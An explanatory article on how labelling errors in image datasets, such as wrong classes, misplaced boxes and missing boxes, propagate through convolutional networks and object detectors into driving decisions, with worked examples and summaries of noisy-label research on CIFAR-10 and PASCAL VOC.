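# How labelling errors in training images pass through convolutional networks into downstream decisions

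## How an image label becomes a driving decision

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises patterns in images. Engineers train it on many images, each with a label, which is the answer that a person or labelling software has recorded for that image. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the labels, so engineers do not write the rules for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post themselves. In image classification, the label is one class name, such as "truck". In object detection, the task that matters for driving, the label gives a class name for each object in the picture and a box around it. A network that outputs such boxes is called a detector.

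Labels contain mistakes, and the training procedure has no other source of right answers. A mistake can therefore change what the network learns and, through the network, how a car drives. The size of the effect on the car depends on the kind of mistake and on the steps between the label and the brakes.

### From pixels to features

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers. Convolution slides a smaller grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. *Convolutions for Images*, a page of an online textbook on deep learning, gives a minimal example. The image has six rows of eight pixels. The two columns on each side are white (1) and the four in the middle are black (0). The kernel has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. The result is 0 when two neighbouring pixels are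 the same shade, 1 when white changes to black from left to right, and −1 when black changes to white. Every row of the output is therefore 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, and the two nonzero values mark the vertical edges. If the image is turned on its side, the output is all zeros, because the kernel only compares pixels horizontally.

The output grid is a feature map, a record of where in the image a pattern occurs. A convolutional layer usually runs many kernels at once, and the next layer takes the resulting maps as its input. Each further layer widens the receptive field, the patch of the original image that can influence one output value. After two layers of 2 × 2 kernels, a single value depends on nine pixels. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically responds to edges at particular orientations, the second to arrangements of edges, and the third may respond to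 combinations that correspond to parts of familiar objects. A feature is a pattern that the network has learned to respond to. The backbone is the stack of convolutional layers that turns an image into features for the rest of a detector.

### How a label changes the weights

A person chose the weights 1 and −1 above, but training can also find them. In the textbook example, the program starts from two random weights, computes an output and sums the squared differences between that output and the desired one (the edge map). This sum is the loss. The program then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In one run, the loss fell from 16.5 in the second round to 0.27 in the tenth, and the weights ended at 1.04 and −0.93.

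The desired output here acts as a label, so changing it shows what a wrong label would do. Suppose it is zero everywhere, as if an annotator had looked at the image and recorded no edges. The loss is then lowest when both weights are zero, and the kernel responds to nothing. Now suppose the desired output is right in three of the six rows and zero in the other three. All six rows look the same, so no kernel can respond in some and not in others. The loss is lowest when the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and the kernel still finds both edges, at half the strength. A real network has millions of weights and is flexible enough to memorise single training images, so this toy case only suggests a tendency.

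Detectors are trained in the same loop with a different loss. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) uses the log loss for the class of a region, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Training therefore corrects the weights most strongly when the network gives the labelled class a low probability, whether the network or the label is wrong.

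### One street image through a detector

In this example, a camera behind a windscreen takes a picture 1000 pixels wide and 600 high. It shows four pedestrians: a woman close by on the kerb, a man on a crossing, a child half hidden by a parked van, and someone far down the street, only twenty pixels tall. The detector uses the design that Ren, He and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Faster R-CNN*.

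The image first passes through the backbone, whose last feature map in this design has one cell for every 16-by-16-pixel block, about 60 by 40 cells in all. The distant pedestrian is little more than one cell tall. Most modern detectors add a component that supplies feature maps at several scales, so that objects of different sizes each have a suitable map (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022, *What's in the Black Box?*).

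Next the detector looks for candidate regions, called proposals. It lays nine reference boxes, or anchors, over every cell, in three sizes and three shapes, for roughly 20,000 in total. A small network scores each anchor for how likely it is to contain an object of any kind and adjusts its edges. Many of the resulting boxes cover the same thing, and detectors measure this overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the woman's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a second box of that size four pixels to the side shares 3,600 pixels with it out of 4,400, an IoU of 0.82. The same shift reduces the overlap much more for the distant pedestrian, whose box measures 8 by 20. It leaves 80 shared pixels out of 240, an IoU of 0.33.

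When two proposals overlap with an IoU above 0.7, the detector keeps the one with the higher score. About 2,000 remain, and Ren and colleagues pass at most the 300 highest-scoring to the second stage. There the network computes a probability for each object class and for a catch-all background class. The region around the child might get 0.64 for pedestrian, 0.06 for cyclist and 0.30 for background. The probability of the object class becomes the detection's confidence score. The network also refines the box by offsets relative to the box's size, so an offset of 0.1 moves a box 40 pixels wide by four pixels.

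The detections then pass through two filters. The first, the detection threshold, discards every detection below a set score. Miller and colleagues set it at 0.3 in their experiments, but no value suits every purpose, since a low threshold lets lamp posts through and a high one drops people. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates. Within each class, it ranks the detections by score and deletes any that overlaps strongly with a higher-scoring one, typically with an IoU above 0.5. If three boxes surround the woman with scores of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.83, NMS keeps only the first.

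During training, the labelled boxes determine what each region counts as. Ren and colleagues treat an anchor as an object if its IoU with some labelled box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that box better. An anchor whose IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3 counts as "not an object", and the remaining anchors are not used in training. In the second stage, a region with an IoU of at least 0.5 takes the class of the labelled box. Girshick draws the background examples from regions whose highest IoU with any labelled box is between 0.1 and 0.5.

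If a pedestrian has no box, these rules turn the anchors over her into examples of "not an object" unless they overlap a labelled neighbour enough. Under Girshick's original rule, the second stage uses a region over her as background only if it also slightly overlaps someone else's labelled box. Later implementations commonly drop that lower limit, so any region over her can serve as a background example. Sampling reduces the effect, because each training step uses only 256 of about 6,000 usable anchors in an image. But training passes over the same images many times, which gives the anchors over her more chances to be sampled.

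### From boxes to braking

Miller and colleagues point out that a detector is one of the first components in a larger system and that its output can determine what later components do. In simplified form, a car has four components after the detector. A tracker matches the boxes in one video frame with those in the next to build a history, called a track, for each object. It usually requires several matches before it confirms a track, because detectors produce stray boxes. A prediction module extends the track into the future. For example, if the child moved 0.7 metres towards the road in the last half second, she may move another 2.8 metres in the next two seconds. A planner compares that path with the car's own and, if they conflict, chooses to slow, stop or steer. A controller turns a decision to slow or stop into brake pressure.

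Delay in this chain increases the distance the car travels before it stops. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second, and with firm braking (7 metres per second squared) it needs about 14 metres to stop. If the child's score crosses the detection threshold half a second late, the car travels nearly 7 metres further before the tracker receives a detection. The class matters as well as the box, since a prediction module is unlikely to predict that an object classified as a litter bin will move into the road.

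Not every detector error affects braking. A tracker can carry an object through a frame or two without a detection, and radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) may register what the camera system missed. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat labelling errors as passing from the data through the model to the system's final decisions. They interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, mostly in the automotive field. Their evidence is therefore informed judgement about the whole chain, and they did not measure the effect of any particular labelling error on braking.

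### What can be wrong with a label

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) sort the errors in detection datasets into three types. A label is missing when a visible object has no box, as when an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in the shade of a tree. This is the most common type in all four datasets they relabelled, counting objects of every size. A wrong class label names the wrong kind of object. An expert in the study by Saeeda and colleagues described how different people label the same vehicle as a car, a truck or a van. A misplaced box marks a real object but fits it badly. Another expert warned against boxes that are too small, because a system that underestimates an object's size has trouble avoiding it.

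Each type of error affects the training loss differently. A wrong class label pushes the network towards confusing two kinds of object, though the network still learns that an object is there. A misplaced box trains the network on wrong offsets, and if the box is far enough off, regions that fit the real object fall below the IoU limit and become background examples. A missing label can only train the network to treat the object's region as background. It gives no training on where the object's edges lie, because Girshick's loss omits the box term for background regions.

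Errors of any of these types can also be random, meaning that they occur regardless of what the object looks like. An annotator who skips one pedestrian in twenty, whether near or far, in sun or in shade, makes random errors. The skipped pedestrians look just like the labelled ones, so the network, like the two-weight kernel with its six identical rows, cannot tell which cases have wrong labels except by memorising them.

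Systematic errors depend on an object's appearance, size or situation. If annotators leave out every distant pedestrian, distance predicts which labels are missing, and the network can fit the labels perfectly by learning to classify distant pedestrians as background. More data from the same annotators would only reinforce this error.

Such patterns can have mundane causes. Experts told Saeeda and colleagues about annotators who consistently mislabelled a subset of objects, such as red cars, annotators who trusted automatic labelling tools too readily, and guidelines that required labels for "relevant" pedestrians without defining relevance. One expert who reviewed their list of error types said systematic errors cause models to learn incorrect patterns. The reasoning above makes this plausible, but it remains an opinion until somebody trains detectors on labels with each kind of error and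 compares them. The two kinds also mix in practice, since a tired annotator makes slips everywhere but probably makes more of them on small objects.

In the cases that follow, "salient" means roughly what "relevant" means in those guidelines. A salient object matters to the decision at hand, whether or not it stands out visually. Much computer vision research, however, uses the word for whatever stands out. The child behind the van is salient to a car about to pass, even if only her head and one arm are visible, but a bright red bus parked behind a fence is not.

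### Scoring a detector

Researchers test a detector by comparing its detections with labelled boxes on images kept out of training. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class, its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled object is at least 0.5 (the usual threshold), and no higher-scoring detection has already been matched to that object. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. An object with no correct detection is a false negative.

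Suppose the detector returns five pedestrian detections for the street image. The table ranks them by score, and each row gives the precision and recall for all detections up to and including that row.

| Score | What the box covers | IoU with the label | Correct? | Precision | Recall | Score after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Woman on the kerb | 0.82 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
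| 0.90 | Man on the crossing | 0.74 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.72 | Litter bin | 0 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.64 | Child behind the van | 0.61 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.44 | Distant pedestrian, four pixels off | 0.33 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The last row counts against the detector twice, once as a false detection and once because the distant pedestrian remains a missed object.

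Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises by a quarter at the first, second and fourth detections, where precision is 1, 1 and 0.75. The distant pedestrian adds nothing, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth or sample the curve, and when there are several classes they report the mean of the class APs, called mAP. Neither measure accounts for salience, so missing the man on the crossing would lower recall by as much as missing the figure at the end of the street.

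The last column halves every score. The order of the detections stays the same, so each row keeps its precision and recall, and AP is still 0.69. NMS does not change either, because it depends only on which of two scores is higher. The detection threshold, however, is fixed. With the original scores, all five detections pass a threshold of 0.4, and the detector finds three of the four pedestrians. After halving, only the woman and the man pass, and the child disappears from the output. Recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50, while precision rises to 1.00. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the halved scores would pass.

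An engineer could repair this damage by halving the threshold too. The repair fails when a labelling error lowers the scores of some objects and not others, because that also changes the ranking, which no single threshold can restore. In either case, a benchmark that reports only AP may reveal little about what a tracker will receive at the threshold in use.

The cases below enter this chain at different points, but the same questions apply to each: what was wrong with the labels, what did the network learn from them, and what changed in the output or decision?

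## CIFAR-10 with wrong class labels: what happens to the features

Image classification doesn't use bounding boxes, so it isolates one kind of labelling error, the wrong class label. Most experiments in this section use CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as truck, automobile, deer and horse. Networks train on 50,000 of them. Researchers treat the published labels as correct, replace some with wrong ones, and compare the trained networks.

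### How a wrong label reverses the gradient

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Training uses the log loss described earlier, also called cross-entropy. If the label is a list with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class, the gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's numbers is the prediction minus the label.

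Suppose there are three classes, truck, automobile and ship, and the network gives a photograph of a truck the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With the correct label, (1, 0, 0), the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so the next step raises the score for truck and lowers the other two. If an annotator has recorded "automobile", the label is (0, 1, 0) and the gradient becomes (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The next step then lowers the score for truck, raises the score for automobile, and lowers the score for ship by the same small amount as before. The step is also larger, because the absolute values of the entries add up to 1.6 instead of 0.6.

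Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, calculate each image's gradient by multiplying the difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label by a matrix that describes how each weight affects the class scores. The label enters the calculation only through that difference. Because the matrix covers the weights of all layers, a wrong label can alter the early kernels that respond to edges as well as the layer that names the class. An object without a box in a detection dataset produces the same kind of gradient, with background as the recorded class.

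### Right labels first, wrong labels later

The table shows the truck at different stages of training. An untrained network gives all three classes about the same probability, and a well-trained one gives nearly all the probability to one class. The last column adds up the truck entries for ten similar photographs of trucks, nine labelled "truck" and one labelled "automobile". A negative total raises the probability of truck.

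| Stage | Prediction | Gradient if the label is truck | Gradient if the label is automobile | Truck entry summed over nine right labels and one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | −5.7 |
| Partly trained | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.70, −0.80, 0.10) | −2.0 |
| Nearly certain | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) | +0.8 |

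At the start, the gradients from the ten photographs are about equal in size, so the nine correctly labelled ones outweigh the mislabelled one. As the predictions for the nine improve, their gradients shrink, while the gradient from the mislabelled photograph grows. If the ten photographs looked identical to the network, training would settle where the gradients cancel, at a probability of 0.9 for truck, much as the two-weight kernel settled at half strength when half of its rows had wrong labels. Real photographs differ in background, lighting and stray pixels. A flexible network can lower the loss further through memorisation, using these details to give the mislabelled photograph its recorded class while keeping the predictions for the other nine near certainty.

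Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later, its predictions for those images switched to the wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues also proved that this happens in a much simpler model. The data are two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the classifier is linear, with no hidden layers. Coin flips replace a random fraction of the labels. The theorem holds when the points scatter little in each dimension and the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples. If coin flips replace 20% of the labels, so that about 10% are wrong, the number of dimensions must be between 90% and 100% of the number of examples. At first, all examples have similar weight in the gradient, so it points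 in the direction that separates the true classes. Once the classifier has learned that direction, the rest of the gradient points in other directions, and a high-dimensional space has enough of these to fit every wrong label separately. The proof covers only the linear model. For deep networks, Liu and colleagues relied on the shared form of the gradient and on experiments.

Early-learning regularisation counters wrong labels by adding a term to the loss that pulls the network's new predictions for each image towards its past ones. Since the early predictions are mostly right, the term weakens the gradients from wrong labels and stops the gradients from right labels from fading.

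### What a later theory proves about convolutional networks

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the account from linear classifiers, which have no features to learn, to a small convolutional network. Each of its artificial images has two patches. One patch holds the signal, a fixed pattern whose sign is positive in one class and negative in the other, and the second holds random noise unrelated to the class. In a photograph of an airplane, the wings would be signal and the particular clouds behind them noise. The network applies trainable kernels to both patches, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest with fixed weights, so only the first of its two layers learns. Each training label has a fixed chance, below one half, of being wrong.

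The proof writes every kernel as the sum of its random starting weights, a multiple of the signal pattern, and a multiple of each training image's noise patch. The signal multiple measures how much the kernel has learned about the class, and the noise multiples measure how much it has memorised about individual images. Han and colleagues follow these quantities through gradient descent and find two stages.

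By the end of the first stage, the signal part is larger than every noise part, and the network assigns every training image to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero, which requires the network to fit the wrong labels too. For a fixed share of the mislabelled images, the noise part overtakes the signal part and the prediction changes to the wrong label. In the same set-up without wrong labels, the network relies on the signal throughout, and the error on new images stays small.

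The theorems require more pixels in a patch than roughly the square of the number of training images, as well as small starting weights and a small learning rate. The signal must also be neither too strong nor too weak, so that the network learns it and memorises noise at comparable speeds. Under these conditions, the final error rate on test images is at least half the lower of the two flip rates. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the network misclassifies at least 10% of the test images. The bound applies to an unusual kind of test image, which reuses the noise patch of a random training image with some fresh noise added. Han and colleagues chose it to imitate backgrounds and other irrelevant details that recur outside the training set. The bound does not cover test images whose irrelevant details are all new.

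A check on photographs used VGG, an older and deeper convolutional design, trained on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled training images, measured against the wrong labels, first fell and then climbed to 100%. Accuracy on the test set stayed below that of a network trained without flips. SHAP is a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. After epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass over the training set), the pixels SHAP marked as important for mislabelled images traced wings and car outlines. After epochs 81 and 121, the important pixels were scattered, with many in the background.

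The theory supports early stopping, the common practice of ending training when accuracy on a separate set of labelled images peaks. It also supports identifying wrong labels by their high loss. At the end of the first stage, a loss threshold of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) separates all the right labels from the wrong ones. Both results assume random errors, which Han and colleagues name as a limitation. In their model, the mislabelled images have nothing in common except their true class. If annotators had labelled every truck photographed from the front as an automobile, the frontal view would itself be a signal, and there would be no reason to expect the network to learn it late.

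### Errors that people make

Before 2021, most experiments on wrong labels used errors inserted by a computer program. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human errors by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each task covered ten images and paid three cents, plus bonuses for workers who completed more tasks than average. Three workers labelled each image independently. Wei and colleagues did not use the published labels to accept or reject answers, and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

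The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has five sets of labels. Three contain the first, second and third answer for each image, a fourth contains the majority answer, and the "worst" set uses a wrong answer wherever at least one worker gave one. Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on each set. For comparison, they also generated artificial errors, with each class mislabelled as each other class at the same rate as in the human labels, but regardless of what the individual image looked like. The values in the artificial column below are those in the human column plus the gap they report.

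| Training labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy with human errors | Test accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published labels | taken as 0% | 92.9% | – |
| Majority answer | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First answer | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Second answer | 18.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Third answer | 17.6% | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| Worst answer | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Majority-vote labels are wrong for 9% of the images. Human errors at that rate lower accuracy by about five percentage points, and artificial errors at the same rate by less than one. For the worst set of labels, the accuracy difference between the two kinds of error is nine points.

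Human errors do more damage than artificial ones because they depend on the image. All three workers agreed on 60.3% of the images and were all correct on 59.8%. On the remaining 0.5%, about 240 images, all three chose the same wrong class without seeing one another's answers. If workers erred independently at the observed rates and picked among the nine wrong classes at random, this would happen on about three images. Some of the excess comes from similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles, which workers swapped at a rate of roughly 25 to 30%, far more than other pairs. Wei and colleagues also divided the images of each class into five groups with similar features and found that the pattern of wrong answers differed between groups of the same class, which similarity between classes does not explain. The artificial errors showed no such differences, and in a statistical test the probability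 of so large a contrast arising by chance was about 2 in 10^36.

Wei and colleagues also measured memorisation by counting the training images for which the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. Networks reached this level on wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors. The researchers attribute this to ambiguous images, which people are more likely to mislabel. The gradient arithmetic fits their explanation. If the network predicts (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) for a blurry truck, the label "automobile" leaves a gap of 0.55 to close, compared with 0.8 for the clearer truck above. Other blurry trucks probably have the same wrong label and push the weights in the same direction.

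The word "memorise" may therefore cover two things here. A network can become highly confident in a wrong label by fitting details of one photograph, or by learning a pattern that carries over to new images, such as that blurry trucks count as automobiles. The 0.95 criterion cannot distinguish between the two. The lower test accuracy suggests that pattern learning accounts for part of the effect, which would place the label errors in CIFAR-10N between random and systematic.

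CIFAR-100N, a second dataset from the same study, uses images from a collection with 100 classes. One worker labelled each image, first choosing one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, with an example photograph of every class to consult. Of the final labels, 40.2% were wrong, and 25.6% were in the wrong broad group. Some of these "errors" are defensible. When an image shows a man holding a flatfish, the published label is often "flatfish", but workers tended to answer "man". Accuracy fell from 76.7% with the published labels to 55.5% with the workers' labels. Artificial errors did almost as much harm, leaving accuracy only 1.2 points higher. The large extra harm from human errors in CIFAR-10N may therefore not occur in every dataset.

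Image-dependent errors are also harder to find. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (Ortego, Arazo and colleagues, 2019) compared errors spread evenly over all classes with errors that followed the confusions of existing image classifiers. Wrong labels had clearly higher losses than right ones when the errors were spread evenly, but the losses overlapped much more when the errors followed classifier confusions, and sorting labels by loss then worked poorly. More elaborate methods still recovered a lot of accuracy. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, an enhanced version of early-learning regularisation with two networks reached 91.1%, and the best method in the comparison reached 92.7%, almost as high as standard training on the published labels. On CIFAR-100N, the best result was 71.1%, well below the 76.7% from standard training on the published labels.

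### Which layers carry the damage

The gradient from a wrong label passes through every layer, but it does not necessarily harm them all equally. If only the final layers were damaged, an engineer could keep the backbone and retrain the rest on a small set of clean labels. Researchers have looked for the damage with probes and by altering parts of a trained network, and the results at first appear to disagree.

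A probe measures how useful a network's features are at a given depth. The researcher freezes the trained network and uses the features at that depth to classify correctly labelled images. A linear probe trains a single new layer on those features. A nearest-neighbour probe finds the training images with the most similar features and predicts their most common class.

Ortego and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on 100 classes with some wrong labels, then trained linear probes on the features from each of its four blocks to separate 25 other classes. They used reduced versions of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, rather than CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the network had fitted the wrong labels. Features from the last block got worse as the share of wrong labels rose, while those from the first three blocks showed no loss. However, when 80% of the labels were flipped evenly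 across classes, features from all four blocks got worse. Even then, the correct label was about 25 times as common within each class as any single wrong one, so the network still had something to learn from. Their CIFAR-10 experiments did not include probes, but accuracy with standard training also fell most steeply between 60% and 80% flipped labels. It was 93.9% with no flips, 87.8% with 20%, 83.3% with 40%, 75.7% with 60% and 43.7% with 80%.

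They also produced class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a class. For mislabelled images that the network had memorised, they compared the maps for the true and recorded classes. In a photograph of candles labelled "lobster", the map for the recorded class spread from the candles over the whole lamp. In a photograph of a bridge labelled "dock", it left out the right-hand part of the bridge. These maps suggest that the network finds whatever regions fit the recorded class and skips some that would contradict it. However, they are a handful of chosen examples, and because they show the output of the complete network, they cannot show in which layer the change occurs.

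In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) gave every CIFAR-10 image a random class. Their network consisted of an encoder, which was an 18-layer ResNet without its final layer, and a projector, a small network with one hidden layer that turned the encoder's features into class scores. After training on the plain images, a nearest-neighbour probe of the encoder reached 12.4% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The untrained encoder had reached 40.6%, so training had destroyed useful structure. Accuracy fell more at deeper layers. It dropped from 36.9% to 34.3% at the earliest point measured, and to 10.5% at the deepest.

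The result changed when the researchers used data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. They cropped, flipped and recoloured the images, turned some grey, and blended pairs together. The network again learned every random label, but the probe of the encoder now reached 76.2%, compared with 91.3% after training on correct labels with the same alterations. A further probe could predict the random labels better than chance only from the projector's features, so the network had memorised the labels in the projector while its encoder learned about the images.

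Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. A network can memorise 50,000 images but not an endless supply of altered copies, so it has to learn to group the copies of each image. Features that survive cropping and recolouring also help tell classes apart. In a control experiment, they replaced the altered copies with different photographs of the same true class, 50 for each of 1,000 images, all sharing that image's random label. The probe's accuracy fell back to 12.4%, which shows that sharing a true class is not enough. The 76.2% came from the resemblance between copies, since the random labels carried no information about the ten classes.

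These probe results fit the simple explanation that early layers learn general features and the last layers memorise. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested that explanation by intervening in trained networks. The main example was a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped at random.

In every layer, including the last, the mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths combined. While the network was memorising the wrong labels, the two contributions also pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected when the error signal is prediction minus label.

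Next, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time with a copy saved earlier in training. Restoring the last layers to a point before memorisation had little effect, although it should have erased the memorised labels if those layers held them. The layers that did matter varied between architectures, and they mattered for correctly labelled images too.

In a third, stricter test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The reset layer was not retrained on those images, so the other layers must have held the information. Recovering the wrong labels shows that the reset layer was unnecessary for memorisation, but failing to recover them doesn't show that it was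 necessary, because retraining may have arrived at a different solution. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network recovered more than 70% of the wrong labels at one point while one layer was being retrained, but less than 10% by the end.

Finally, Maini and colleagues switched off channels (the feature maps that individual kernels produce) one at a time until the prediction for a given training image changed. On average, this took 5.1 channels or single units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the important channels were spread over many layers. They then designed a training method that reserves a few channels for each image, to confine memorisation to known channels. The same layers held both useful features and memorised labels, but switching off the reserved channels after training reduced agreement with the wrong labels from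 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%.

The probes and the interventions conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A probe on new images shows whether a layer still separates the classes. A layer can do this even if a few of its channels also respond to individual mislabelled photographs, since those channels rarely matter for other images. The early blocks in the ImageNet experiment could therefore be intact and still contain memorised labels.

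The claim by Anagnostidis and colleagues that only the last layers memorise is harder to reconcile with the retraining tests. They probed the encoder for the random labels and did not find them. This may be because a nearest-neighbour search compares all features at once and could miss information held in five channels out of hundreds. The difference in training may also explain the result, since they used entirely random labels, strong augmentation and thousands of epochs, while Maini and colleagues used 10% wrong labels and 50 epochs. Running both tests on the same network would help to decide between these explanations. Until then, the evidence suggests that features become less generally useful mainly in the last block, but it does not show that wrong labels end up only in the last layers.

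### Features reused for another task

Where the damage occurs matters in practice because engineers seldom train a large network from scratch. They usually pre-train a backbone on a large, cheaply labelled dataset and then adapt it to their task. Errors in the pre-training labels could then affect the final system even if the labels for its own task are correct.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pre-trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels flipped at random. They then froze each network and trained only a new linear layer for another task. In the fourteen in-domain tasks, which ranged from flowers and pets to satellite images, the new task's training and test images were of the same kind. In the out-of-domain tasks they differed, so the new layer might be trained on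 photographs and then be tested on sketches or clip art.

When 5 or 10% of the pre-training labels were wrong, average accuracy on the in-domain tasks improved slightly, but higher shares reduced it. On the out-of-domain tasks, any wrong labels reduced accuracy, and it kept falling as their share grew. The same pattern appeared after pre-training on captioned images with some of the captions swapped.

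Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the singular values of the features, which measure how much the features vary along each of a set of independent directions. If three directions have singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 80% of the total, and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread, is 0.64. With values of 5, 3 and 2, the largest accounts for only 50% and the entropy rises to 1.03. Wrong labels in pre-training had the same kind of effect, reducing the largest value's share and raising the entropy. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small increase in spread gives the new layer more distinctions to use, while a larger one reflects directions that only served to memorise wrong labels. They link the weaker dominant direction to the losses out of domain. These links are correlations, though a tuning method that reshapes the singular values did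 improve accuracy on both kinds of task.

Later work has shown that the outcome depends on how much of the network engineers retrain. *Good Enough?* (2025) examined medical image segmentation, in which a network marks the outline of organs in scans. It compared networks pre-trained on labels of very different quality and then trained further on a clean dataset. One set of labels, generated with the segmentation model MedSAM, was so poor that networks trained on it did badly on their original task. After further training, these networks scored about as well as those pre-trained on much better labels, and clearly better than networks without pre-training. Chen and colleagues, whose findings appear to conflict with this result, kept the backbone frozen, whereas the medical networks continued training from the pre-trained weights on clean labels. The medical task was also close to the original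 one, so the study did not test the out-of-domain case in which Chen and colleagues found the most consistent harm.

Another option is to leave labels out of pre-training. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) first trained networks on a dataset's images without the faulty labels, then trained them on those labels as usual. This improved their accuracy and their ability to identify wrong labels. The result is consistent with the random-label experiment, where useful features came from altered copies of the images. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) studies the question in language models, where it describes tolerance to errors in pre-training data as little explored compared with image classification.

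Chen and colleagues mention detection for autonomous driving as an application where errors from pre-training may matter. Retraining a driving detector's backbone on road images could undo some of that damage, as it did for the medical networks. But those networks had clean labels for that step, and road datasets contain errors of their own, most often objects with no bounding box.

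## PASCAL VOC with deleted boxes: how a missing label lowers a detector's scores

Researchers can measure the effect of missing labels by deleting boxes from an almost fully labelled dataset. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) did this with PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with boxes around 20 kinds of everyday objects. They randomly deleted 30, 40 or 50% of the training boxes in each class and left the photographs unchanged. They then trained the second stage of a Faster R-CNN detector on the remaining boxes and tested it on images with complete labels.

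With every box in place, the detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 81.3%. Deleting 30% of the boxes reduced this to 76.8%. The result surprised Wu and colleagues, who concluded that detectors are "fairly robust" to missing annotations. That conclusion is fair for how the detector ranks its detections, which is what mAP measures. But the confidence scores also fall, which matters for a car that discards detections below a fixed threshold.

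### One missing box, two effects

Suppose an annotator skips the man on the crossing in the earlier street image, and the network gives a region around him a probability of 0.8 for pedestrian and 0.2 for background. If he had a box, the gradient for the pedestrian class (prediction minus label) would be −0.2, and training would slightly raise the region's pedestrian score. Without the box, training loses this correct example and may also use the region as an incorrect background example. The gradient would then be +0.8, so training would lower the score, with a gradient four times as large.

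Wu and colleagues separated these effects in a second version of the experiment. They knew where the deleted boxes had been, so they excluded from training every region that matched one. The detector still had fewer examples to learn from, but it no longer received the false background examples. The last two columns of the table are differences between their published values.

| Boxes deleted | mAP with standard training | mAP without the false background examples | Points lost to having fewer examples | Points lost to false background |
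|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.3 | – | – | – |
| 30% | 76.8 | 79.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 74.6 | 77.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 74.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

Each effect accounts for roughly half of the drop in score. A training method that only neutralises the false background can therefore recover about half of the drop, and recovering the rest requires more labelled objects.

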